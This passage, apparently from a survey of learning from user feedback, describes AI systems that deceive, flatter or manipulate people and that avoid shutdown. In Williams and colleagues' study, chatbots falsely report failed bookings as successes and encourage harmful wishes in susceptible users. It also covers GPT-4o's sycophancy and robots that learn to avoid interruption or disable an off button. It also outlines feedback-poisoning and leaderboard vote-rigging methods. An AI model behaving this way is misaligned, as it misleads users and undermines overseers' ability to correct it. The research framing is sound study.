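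| The user's verdict, read without error | Plain | 42 | Three reached 54–61, two stayed at 14–19 |
| The model itself | Plain | 27 | Fell from 55 on day 7 |
| The model itself, with the user's words | Plain | 23 | Fell from 45 on day 7 |
| Separate reader, first version | Plain | 40 | Four of five reached 34–59 |
| Separate reader, second version | Realistic | 23 | Two reached 55 and 57, three collapsed to 0–3 |
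| Separate reader, third version | Realistic | 45 | Four reached 53–60, one collapsed to 0 |
| No learning | Plain | 14 | Stayed near the start |

Training mainly changed how often the model bought something before running out of steps. Before training, it did so in only 19% of the tests. When the true outcome determined which examples the model trained on, it did so in 99% of them by day 14, but the purchases matched the requests no better than before. A collapsed model had mostly stopped buying anything.

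Models that judged themselves learned quickly and then declined. Five year-long runs that also took account of the user's words peaked at an average of 52 around day 6, fell back to their starting level by day 14 and ended the year at 5. Three other ways of adding or updating the trained weights, two of which froze earlier learning, didn't prevent the decline. Kongsilp can't attribute the decline entirely to self-judgement, because these models also retried failed tasks and trained on the retries, while the models that learned from true outcomes did not.

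**Polite give-ups.** The separate reader was another small language model, which was given the request and the user's reaction but not the attempt. Its second version misjudged users who gave up politely. One user, after the model attempting the request had bought nothing, wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The reader gave this the top score with 92% confidence. Three of the five runs trained on between one and three such give-ups on the first night and had collapsed by the next morning.

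A rough calculation suggests that this was to be expected. Of the 30 attempts on the first day, about 24 would end without a purchase, and about half of those users would give up. In a later check, the reader mistook 15.8% of give-ups and polite complaints for success. At that rate, about two failed attempts would become false lessons on the first night. Each step also counted as a separate training example, so a failed 15-step attempt had as much weight as five successful three-step attempts. When each attempt counted once and training waited for five new lessons, two of five runs still collapsed.

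The third version first checked whether a reaction gave a clear verdict on the result, and scored only those that did. It misclassified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, but it also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% compared with 70%. A larger model wouldn't necessarily have done better. The 32-billion-parameter model that labelled the training data misclassified about half of the politely unhappy and sarcastic reactions as approval, although it had generated them itself.

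Kongsilp continued the third version's runs to day 60. The four that hadn't collapsed fell to scores of 9–22, although only 2–10% of their lessons were failures. They received about two lessons a day. Models that learned from true outcomes received about 20 a day, and their scores stayed near 62. The shortage of lessons may not fully explain the decline, since runs with the first version had even fewer lessons and kept their gains, though those runs lasted only 14 days.

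Overfitting may also explain the fading. Each night, training repeated the latest 150 steps, or about 45 lessons. The model therefore trained on each lesson for two or three nights at 20 lessons a day, but for about three weeks at two a day. To test whether the low number of lessons alone causes the fading, Kongsilp proposes limiting a model that learns from true outcomes to two lessons a day.

Among the 97 WebShop runs that learned something in their first 14 days, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81, or −0.61 without the runs that used true outcomes). Kongsilp notes that this is partly circular, because a collapsed model produces only failures to learn from. The first night is better evidence, since all the runs started at about the same level. Seven of the 20 runs with a separate reader learned from a failure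 that night, and six of those seven ended with scores of 0–3. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it had never learned anything.

**Customers who can't see the result**

The experiment from the first section used the third version in τ²-bench, a customer-service simulation. In that experiment, 80% of the lessons were failures for which the customer had thanked the model. Over 30 days, the larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4%.

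The average combines very different results for retail and airline tasks. In a check before training, the reader accepted 50% of successes and 6% of failures in retail, so $J$ was 0.44. For airline tasks, it accepted 6% of successes and 30% of failures, so $J$ was −0.24. A likely reason is that the correct response to some airline requests is to refuse, and customers seldom thank an agent for that. Copying accepted attempts would then multiply the odds of success by 0.2 per round, lowering a 25% success rate to about 6% after the first. In the actual runs, the larger model's airline success rate fell from 25% to 2%. These acceptance rates are rough because the check covered only 292 conversations across three kinds of task, but they suggest that training on the reader's choices made the agent more likely to fail at airline tasks.

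Correct lessons also caused problems. When the larger model learned from true outcomes, nearly three-quarters of its lessons came from airline tasks, where it succeeded most often. Its success rate rose from 28% to 35% on airline tasks but fell from 32% to 10% on telephone-support tasks, which it never practised.

Kongsilp is the sole author, and his company funded the work. The users were all simulated, and he designed the WebShop ones himself. His instructions for labelling the third version's training data included a polite give-up almost identical to the one that the second version had got wrong. Most conditions had only three to five runs, and larger models may judge their own work better. The experiments show that small models can collapse in these ways, but not how often this would happen in real products.

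### Poor demonstrations in control

People's corrections can also contain random or systematic errors. A model that copies many corrections from a driver whose steering wobbles randomly around a good line learns roughly the good line, but if the driver always brakes late, the model learns to brake late too. In Luo and colleagues' simulations, methods that copied the supervisor got worse as the supervisor's skill fell, while RLIF's performance mostly held up because its supervisors could still judge well.

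Peng and colleagues write that an appendix to their PVP paper will show how poor demonstrations damage learning. The appendix contains no experiment, only the bound on undesired actions during training, $\kappa+\epsilon\psi$, from the section on takeovers.

Fatigue could raise that bound, as a hypothetical example shows. The person controls 37% of the steps, as in PVP's main test. When rested, they miss a bad action in 0.5% of steps and err in 2% of the steps they control, so the bound is 1.2% of steps. If fatigue raises those rates to 3% and 10%, the bound rises to 6.7%.

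PVP's results don't show how well the method works when supervisors are tired, because Peng and colleagues limited each session to an hour and gave supervisors at least three hours' rest afterwards. They suggest handling bad demonstrations with a separate penalty for dangerous outcomes, but that requires a way to detect such outcomes without relying on the supervisor.

### Star ratings and search queries

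Explicit ratings can be noisy too. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) studied feedback on eBay, where software translated English product titles into Spanish. Users had given 148,000 star ratings to 69,412 translated titles. When three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of these translations, their average ratings had practically no correlation with the users' (−0.05), though the annotators also agreed little with one another. One user gave a single star to the translation of a bean-seed listing, which the annotators rated 4.66 out of 5. Kreutzer and colleagues point out that users may have been rating the product, its picture or the purchase rather than the translation.

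Training on the ratings was hardly better than training on randomized ratings. The original system scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Using the ratings as a reward gave a score of 28.2, whether or not they were shuffled among the translations. Training the system to copy only the five-star translations raised the score to 34.4, but copying an equally large random selection raised it to 34.2. Nearly all of that gain came from seeing product titles, which the original training data lacked.

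The implicit feedback came from searches. When a Spanish-speaking user clicked on a translated title, the researchers rewarded words in it that matched the user's query. A search for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock), for instance, favours "candado" over "cerradura", another Spanish word for lock. The share of query words that appeared in the translated titles rose from 46% for the original system to 68%, compared with 63% for copying the logged translations without this reward. BLEU was only slightly higher than with copying, at 34.5 compared with 34.4.

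The searches were clearly more useful than the star ratings, but mainly for learning to use the words that customers search for. They also carried more information, since a star rating is one number for a whole title and a query contains words the user would choose. This advantage may not hold for implicit feedback in general, since Liu and colleagues found mixed results from training on implicit feedback in chat logs.

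### Defences and their costs

Abstaining when a reaction is unclear gives fewer but cleaner lessons. At a 10% success rate, the reader in the earlier table produces 16 lessons per 100 attempts, 56% of them from failed attempts. A stricter reader that accepts 20% of successes and 1% of failures produces about three, 31% of them from failed attempts. Abstaining also favours users who speak plainly, so the system may learn little about what suits everyone else.

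Keeping the reader separate and frozen prevents the learner from changing how its work is judged. In Kongsilp's runs with the first version, the reader's accuracy on a fixed set of reactions was 82.6% at the start and 82.8% two weeks later. But a frozen reader also keeps its weaknesses. When Kongsilp left one type of task out of the second version's training, the reader mistook up to 8.1% of negative reactions to those tasks for approval, well above his 3% target. A company that adds features would have to keep checking and retraining its reader.

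Training can also correct for wrong labels if the developer knows how often they occur. If $\tilde r$ is 1 for an accepted attempt and 0 for a rejected one, a standard correction replaces it with

$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}.$$

For the reader that accepts 70% of successes and 10% of failures, an accepted attempt counts as 1.5 and a rejected one as about −0.17, so that successes average 1 and failures average 0. This correction makes scores vary more from one attempt to the next, so training needs more data.

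The correction works only if the error rates match the situation. If the rates Kongsilp measured for retail were applied to airline tasks, successes would average 0 and failures 0.55, so training would still favour failure. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) estimates one of the rates during training by having a small language model recheck rejected mathematics answers. This is harder with users' reactions, because a second reader sees the same polite thanks. A developer could ask a sample of users to check the result, but this would interrupt them.

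Replaying old lessons helps a model retain skills it no longer practises, and PVP's equal sampling of takeovers and routine driving serves a similar purpose. But replay also preserves mistakes. One of Kongsilp's collapsed runs kept training on its bad lessons and stayed at 0 for all 60 days. Balancing the replayed lessons across task types might have prevented the narrowing in the customer-service runs, though he didn't test this. Replay also requires a company to keep users' data for longer.

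Checking the outcome directly, for example by running the code or looking up whether the booking exists, works best where possible. In WebShop, it was the only method that kept its gains for a year, although that result comes from a single run. Many requests can't be checked this way, and a system that learns only from those that can may neglect the rest.

Tests before release can stop a bad update from reaching users, as Cursor's do. Kreutzer and colleagues chose to train on logged data partly so that a company could test the new translator before anyone saw its output. The delay makes the data older, though. The tests also catch only what they cover, so they should include skills the model isn't currently being trained on, such as telephone support in Kongsilp's runs.

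A morning test would probably catch an overnight collapse to nearly zero. But it could miss a gradual decline if it compared each version only with the previous day's, since the four runs that faded lost about 38 points between day 14 and day 60, or less than one point a day. Comparing each new version with the best earlier one would reveal the decline, and keeping the best version would let the developer go back to it.

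## Users who shape or falsify feedback deliberately

Strategic feedback is behaviour that a person chooses for its effect on what the system will do later. It is often harmless, as when someone skips a video they would enjoy because they don't want a feed full of similar ones. But a user who likes short answers might exaggerate that preference to make a shared chatbot's answers shorter, which would make it worse for users who want more detail. A hostile user might approve false answers, hoping the chatbot will give them to everyone.

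The human models described earlier mostly assume that people respond sincerely to the behaviour in front of them, so a learner would take the skipped video as a sign of dislike. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, instead describe a user who looks ahead. Let $U(Z_t,B_t)$ be what the user gets out of responding to recommendation $Z_t$ with behaviour $B_t$. A naive user picks the response with the highest $U$ at that moment. A strategic user maximises the expected total over all $T$ recommendations,

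$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}U(Z_t,B_t)\Big],$$

given what they believe about how the algorithm chooses the next one. Suppose that watching a cat video is worth 1 to a user and skipping it is worth 0. They believe that watching it will fill the next ten places with cat videos worth 0.2 each, while skipping it will keep a mixture worth 0.5 each. Watching is then worth 3 in total and skipping is worth 5, so the user skips a video they like.

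### How listeners adapt to an algorithm

Cen and colleagues tested whether people behave this way. They recruited 750 people online to use a music player and analysed data from 657 of them. Each participant had two five-minute sessions in which they could like, dislike or skip songs. The researchers told half the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the general population's taste. Before the second session, they told one group that the algorithm would pay more attention to likes and dislikes, and another that it would pay more attention to listening time. They told a third group neither. The player chose songs at random for everyone, so only the descriptions differed.

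Participants who had heard about likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average in the second session, compared with 6.4 for those who had heard about listening time. The uninformed group was in between. Participants who expected personal recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't. They also skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds and clicked the player's other controls 6.9 more times.

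Some participants may have just done what the instructions seemed to ask for. Against this, Cen and colleagues point out that the group told about listening time gave fewer ratings than the uninformed group, although its instructions didn't mention ratings. But if people were using the information to improve their own recommendations, it should have had a larger effect on those who expected to receive recommendations, and the study found no strong evidence that it did. The effect of promising recommendations is clearer evidence of planning, though the promise could also have made people more interested in the task.

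Afterwards, the researchers asked whether participants ever tried to "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them. One person had given a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they wanted to hear similar bands. ChatGPT classified about 47% of the answers as clear cases of strategic behaviour, 28% as showing none and 25% as unclear. These figures are rough because the classification varied across ten attempts, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points for the 47% figure.

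People also try to influence what others see. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) reports a survey of 100 users, 32 of whom had interacted with or avoided content for that purpose. Some had a public-spirited aim, such as the TikTok readers who organised to promote books by marginalised authors. The paper shows mathematically that such a campaign can help. A recommender that learns from limited data may miss a minority's tastes altogether, and the campaign adds enough data on a niche item for the recommender to learn who would like it. In a simulation with data from the book site Goodreads, recommendations for readers with niche tastes improved and overall accuracy hardly changed. However, 80% of the mainstream readers took part in the simulated campaign, far more than a real one could expect.

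Strategic users make it harder to interpret the product measures that companies use as rewards. If a new algorithm gets more likes, users may prefer its recommendations, or they may be trying harder to steer it away from bad ones.

### How far this carries over to chatbots

The music results are weak evidence about chatbots. A listener who likes a song can expect similar songs soon afterwards, whereas a chatbot user who clicks thumbs-down may never see any effect. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), a study of chat logs, argues that users therefore have little motivation to use such buttons. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) followed individual users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over time and found that their habits changed very little. This gives no sign that people gradually learn to steer the chatbot, though someone could try to do so from the first day.

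*Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) offers a little direct evidence. Sixteen of its 22 participants thought a chatbot called Day was adjusting to their feedback. When the researchers revealed how Day worked, three participants laughed at themselves for having changed their behaviour to try to influence it. The LMSYS users who praised a model to encourage it to break its rules are another example, though they wanted to influence the current conversation and probably weren't thinking about future training.

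Strategic feedback may therefore be rarer in chat than in music or video feeds. But a few determined users can still matter, because most people give no ratings. Developers at Google rated 0.6% of the answers from their coding assistant. At that rate, a million answers would produce 6,000 ratings, and someone who submitted 200 would have supplied about 3% of them.

### Why averages reward exaggeration

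Suppose three users share a chatbot and would like answers of 100, 200 and 300 words. The developer asks each for their ideal length and uses the average, which is 200 if they all answer honestly. The third user can get their preferred 300 words by claiming to want 600, since $(100+200+600)/3=300$. The first user can retaliate by reporting 0, but that only lowers the average to 267.

If the system uses the median (the middle of the three reports), the setting is 200 whether the third user reports 300 or 600. If they report less than 200, the setting moves further from what they want. The other two users can't gain by lying either. A rule is strategyproof if honesty is at least as good as lying for every user, whatever the others report.

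The median limits the effect of exaggeration, but it also ignores some real differences. If the third user truly wanted 900 words, the average would be 400 and the median would still be 200. The median minimizes the total distance from the three users' ideal lengths. But if dissatisfaction grows with the square of that distance, the average is the better compromise.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers and the model trains on their choices. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) finds that, by its measure of a model's impact, standard RLHF produces a weighted average of the impacts each person's reports would have had alone. People can manipulate the result by overstating how strongly they prefer one answer.

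Users can make a mild preference look strong without typing in a number, by never choosing the answer they like less. In the noisily rational model, someone who picks answer A over answer B 60% of the time is estimated to value A more by $\log(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$. If they pick A 99% of the time instead, the estimated difference is 4.6, about eleven times as large.

Users who compare more than two answers have another incentive to misreport their preferences. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in 2024 that standard preference learning can act like the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option points for each option ranked below it. A voter can help their favourite under this rule by ranking its strongest rival last, even if they quite like the rival.

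### The price of making honesty pay

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study what happens when several people label data and each wants the final policy to suit them. They assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of measurable features. In an example based on their proof that an existing method isn't strategyproof, one labeller cares only about brevity and another only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both features, and answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. The system picks the answer with the higher total value.

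| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| True value to the first labeller | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| True value to the second labeller | 0.50 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Value the first labeller reports when pretending to dislike warmth | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total with that false report | 0.50 | 0.75 |

By lying, the first labeller makes the system choose B and gains 0.25, while the second labeller loses 0.50. In the worst case, one dishonest labeller can leave the group with a nearly worthless policy even though an excellent one was available.

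Strategyproof methods also have a serious drawback. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, every such method has cases in which it achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average benefit, where $k$ is the number of labellers. With ten labellers, the limit is a tenth, and more data doesn't raise it. Their proof uses a classic theorem that a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. That voter's favourite may be terrible for everyone else, and both fixed options may be bad.

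Their own method avoids this limit by assuming that the system can adjust every feature independently. The example above breaks the assumption, because no answer has a brevity of 0.75 and is also warm. The method works as follows:

1. It estimates each labeller's feature weights from their comparisons, along with a range of plausible values.
2. For each feature, it takes the median weight across labellers. The plausible ranges give a set of possible medians.
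3. It chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

The method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimates can shift the median. With high probability, labeller $i$ gains no more from lying than a constant times

$$\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $n$ is the number of comparisons per labeller and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The factor $\kappa_i$ is larger when the labeller's comparisons give less information about the policies that the system might choose. Halving this limit takes four times as many comparisons.

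The policy falls short of the best one by at most

$$c_1\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}}+c_2\,k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants and $\kappa^*$ is like $\kappa_i$ but concerns only the best policy. The first term is the cost of using a median instead of an average, and it shrinks as more people take part. The second comes from estimation errors, which the median makes up to $k$ times worse, even if all the labellers want the same thing. If the number of labellers doubles, each must make about four times as many comparisons to keep this term constant, which means eight times as many in total.

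This would be hard to achieve with ordinary users, most of whom give a chatbot little or no feedback. The results are theoretical and assume much simpler rewards than those of a large language model, but they show that a developer can't get honest feedback from any formula without giving up some quality or restricting the problem.

### Planting errors in a shared model

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the best-known early case of hostile users. The company released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016, and two days later its head of research apologised for Tay's "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets", as Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. In *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by a group of users. Tay is a clear example of such an attack, but it is weaker evidence that feedback can cause lasting errors,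 because Microsoft's apology didn't distinguish what Tay had learned from what it was merely repeating.

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a hostile user who, like any other user, could only write requests and vote on the answers. They trained a small open model, with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 examples of feedback, 10% of them from the hostile user.

The votes strongly affected the model's answers to multiple-choice questions. It chose a false claim about an imaginary animal 65% of the time, up from 5% before training. For false financial news, the figure rose from 34% to 81%. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed. But in open-ended answers, the model mostly went back to what it had said before the attack. The exception was insecure code, which appeared in 60% of open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model favour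 something it can already do is easier than replacing what it knows.

Large amounts of honest feedback gave little protection. With 100 hostile examples among about 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. The ordinary feedback was about other subjects, so it did little to correct the false claim. A false claim on a popular subject might be harder to plant, because other users would ask about it and vote for the right answer.

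The attack's effect also depended on the training method. With DPO, which Jin and colleagues used to train on rewritten answers, the corresponding effects were only about 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones. These look much weaker than the main results, although Hillel and colleagues call them comparable. They couldn't test commercial safeguards, so the study doesn't show that one person could carry out this attack on a major chatbot.

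### Defences

A developer can limit how much any one user counts. *Tuning without Peeking* (2025) describes a training method with a proven limit on the harm. If an attacker controls $m$ preferences in each of $b$ rounds and $s$ users take part, the probability that the attacker changes the final model is at most

$$\frac{(2m+1)\,b}{\sqrt{2\pi s}}.$$

With a million users and ten rounds, the limit is 1.2% for one false preference per round, but 80% for a hundred false preferences per round. The guarantee applies only to this method. Hillel and colleagues' results suggest that standard preference training is more fragile.

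Limits per user fail if one person can open many accounts. The median protects against exaggerated reports, but one person can still shift it by adding accounts. In the three-user example, the third user can raise the median from 200 to 300 words by opening two more accounts that also ask for 300.

Other methods give more weight to users who seem reliable. *Users as Annotators* (2025) uses known differences in quality between models to filter and weight preferences from unvetted users. Someone who often prefers the weaker model's answers is probably careless, but a hostile user could pass this filter by voting sensibly on everything except their target. Some researchers have designed payments that reward honest labelling, but Kleine Buening and colleagues think such payments are often impractical.

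The best evidence on detecting coordinated votes comes from Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks language models by users' votes. The votes don't train a model, but the site has the same problem with false feedback. In simulations, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that roughly a thousand votes could change the ranking if the site had no defences. It also concluded that bot detection, limits on how fast people can vote and compulsory logins make an attack substantially more expensive. The site's operators knew of no real attempts at the time, so nobody could measure how many attackers these defences stop.

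*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) is less optimistic and concludes that thorough defence is difficult. It tested a rule that discards a user's next 200 votes after too many identical ones in a row, but attackers can avoid the rule by varying their votes. A filter that removed every coordinated campaign would also wrongly remove the readers who promote neglected authors.

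Personal updates avoid much of the conflict. If a user's feedback changes only their own version of a chatbot, they have no reason to exaggerate to outweigh other people, and a falsehood they plant reaches nobody else. But the company can no longer learn from many users at once. Feedback can also still be insincere, since the listeners in Cen and colleagues' experiment were trying to influence their own recommendations.

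Delaying an update's release gives a developer time to look for planted errors, but a general knowledge test would have missed those in Hillel and colleagues' model. The developer could compare the old and new models on subjects that received unusual bursts of feedback, and separately check whether generated code has become less secure.

### Supervisors with reasons of their own

A trained supervisor of a robot or car has fewer motives to mislead it. They usually want the machine to work, their employer knows who they are, and a false signal could put them in danger. But they may still intervene for their own convenience. A safety driver might take over at the depot gate every evening because they can park faster than the car can and want to go home.

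A method such as RLIF would then penalise the car for approaching the gate, and PVP would label its steering as wrong, even if it was about to park well. An employer could ask drivers to record a reason for each takeover and exclude takeovers made for convenience from training, though this relies on drivers reporting honestly.

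## Systems that learn to influence or avoid feedback

A system can also influence the people whose feedback it learns from. Training raises a score that depends on people's reactions, and a system can raise that score by changing the reactions instead of doing better work. It can influence a person's judgement, for example by flattering them or concealing a failure, or it can influence whether they intervene at all. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training reinforces whatever came before a high score. In two milder cases that have already come up, a reward for human driving also rewarded bad driving, and Jackson and colleagues' coding model escaped penalties by asking questions.

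### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the effects of training a chatbot directly on users' ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, it talked to users played by a language model, which also rated its replies. The researchers labelled the best-rated conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated thumbs-down, then trained the chatbot on them with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which doesn't require good and bad examples to be paired. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

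| Conversation | What the simulated users approved of | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket when the booking tool fails | No mention of the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky first step, such as smoking | The experience that followed the step | To leave out the bad consequences |
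| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

Most real users wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging their drug use, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a population in which only 2% of users approved of harmful replies. Those users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and gave the others appropriate advice. It still did so when the descriptions didn't call anyone gullible.

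A simple calculation shows why a small minority is enough. Suppose a reply scores 1 if the user approves and 0 otherwise, the 2% approve only of harmful replies, and everyone else approves only of sound advice. Always giving sound advice scores 0.98 on average, always giving harmful advice scores 0.02, and matching the reply to the user scores 1.00. A developer would see average approval rise by two percentage points. In conversations with the susceptible users, however, approval rises from 0 to 1, which is a strong training signal if something in the conversation reveals who they are. Paid annotators are harder to target because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer.

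### Safeguards that failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into the training data. This reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when safety data made up 75% of the total.

They then used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This helped in some settings, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter caught much of the openly harmful material, but the chatbot learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained. In the booking task, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Instead, it learned to steer users away from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter often missed this steering, and users might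 miss it too.

Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity often showed no change after training, including when only 2% of users were susceptible. Adding safety data improved the scores while the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations continued, so a developer who relied on these tests would have been falsely reassured.

The study used simulated users, and the researchers chose what those users would reward. They admit that their set-up for advice on risky steps is unrealistic. The results therefore show that models can learn through training to find and exploit susceptible users, but not how many users of a real chatbot are susceptible. As evidence from real people, Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and others, in which models trained on human feedback misled annotators about factual and coding questions.

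### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the behaviour was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

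In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second, more specific account says that the GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes that made better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and so probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

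Several checks came before the release:

- Automated tests generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. They didn't flag sycophancy explicitly, and some were more worried about its tone and style.

OpenAI followed the users' response despite the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was a weak check on the new reward because OpenAI's measures in such trials include the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that had learned to collect approval would therefore score well on both the reward and the trial.

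The accounts don't show how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, gives no figures and reports no training run that removed only the new reward signal. The accounts are still strong evidence that a flattering model can pass a large company's checks and please the users who try it.

### Newer evidence on approval and flattery

Researchers disagree about whether training on human approval creates sycophancy or strengthens an existing tendency. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that both sides are partly right, because "sycophancy" covers two kinds of behaviour. The team tested 13 versions of open models, from before post-training (the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant) to release.

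One kind of sycophancy is deferring to a claim in the question. Every model in the study did this before post-training, and a professor's claim shifted answers more than an unreliable person's did. The other kind is giving up a correct answer when the user objects, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Models rarely did this before post-training, but every post-trained version did it more often, including those trained only to copy example answers, so training on preferences can't be the sole cause. The study used multiple-choice questions and didn't isolate the effect of live users' ratings.

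Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimising a reward makes a model agree with false beliefs more often. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to request $x$, the ideal result of training is

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the original model and $\beta$ sets how hard training pursues the reward. Agreement becomes more common exactly when the average of $e^{\beta r}$ is higher for answers that agree than for answers that correct the user.

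This average depends heavily on the few highest-scoring answers. Suppose a model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time. Every correction scores 1, while 90% of the agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10%, which are especially charming, score 4. Agreeing answers then average only 0.4. With $\beta=0.1$, agreement falls to 19%, but with $\beta=1$ it rises to 37% and with $\beta=2$ to 91%. A new reward could therefore look safe in a cautious trial, yet heavier training on it could produce a model that usually agrees with the false claim.

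Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement with the user, and that this shifted models' behaviour in every configuration they tested. The effect is small for a model that almost always gives the right answer whatever the user believes, because it produces few answers that agree with a user's mistake for training to reinforce.

Users may not correct sycophancy themselves. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of novices solving problems with chatbots, most participants couldn't distinguish a highly sycophantic chatbot from a less sycophantic one. They still rated the less sycophantic one higher for offering alternative ideas and for how much their work improved, so specific questions may reveal what a general rating misses. Some people also value the validation. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious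 concerns about harm in about 9.5% of the online discussions it examined. It also found users who credited ChatGPT's support with improving their mental health.

### Interruptions that bias learning

A robot can change its feedback without changing anyone's opinion if it learns to avoid being interrupted. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Outdoor work therefore earns 0.5 on average, ignoring the time it takes to go out, and the robot learns to stay indoors. The owner wanted to keep the robot dry, not to teach it that outdoor work mattered less. A robot that could disable its off button might learn to do that instead.

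Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy. While it lasts, the agent follows a fixed safe policy, such as moving away from a cliff.

Whether this biases learning depends on how the algorithm values the next situation $s'$. Q-learning uses the best action available there. Sarsa, another standard algorithm, uses the action that the robot actually takes next, which during an interruption is the forced one. Suppose that carrying on from $s'$ is worth 10, the forced retreat is worth 2, the operator interrupts half of the time, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the current step earns no reward:

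| Algorithm | Target for $Q(s,a)$ | Average in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$ | 9 |
| Sarsa | $r+\gamma\,Q(s',a_{\text{taken}})$ | 5.4 |
| Safe Sarsa | $r+\gamma\,Q(s',a_{\text{own}})$ | 9 |

If staying indoors is worth 6, Sarsa learns to avoid the situation and Q-learning doesn't. Orseau and Armstrong's remedy, Safe Sarsa, replaces the forced action in the update with one drawn from the robot's own policy, $a_{\text{own}}$. (The average of 9 assumes that the robot has stopped exploring and picks the best action.)

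The proof for Q-learning requires a finite number of situations and a robot that keeps trying every action in each of them. Interruptions can prevent that, so at first the robot must sometimes ignore the button, and its chance of obeying rises towards 1. A car that sometimes ignored the button would be hard to accept. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, can easily be made safe in this sense. Cursor uses one such method, policy gradient, for code completion.

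### When hiding a fault pays as well as fixing it

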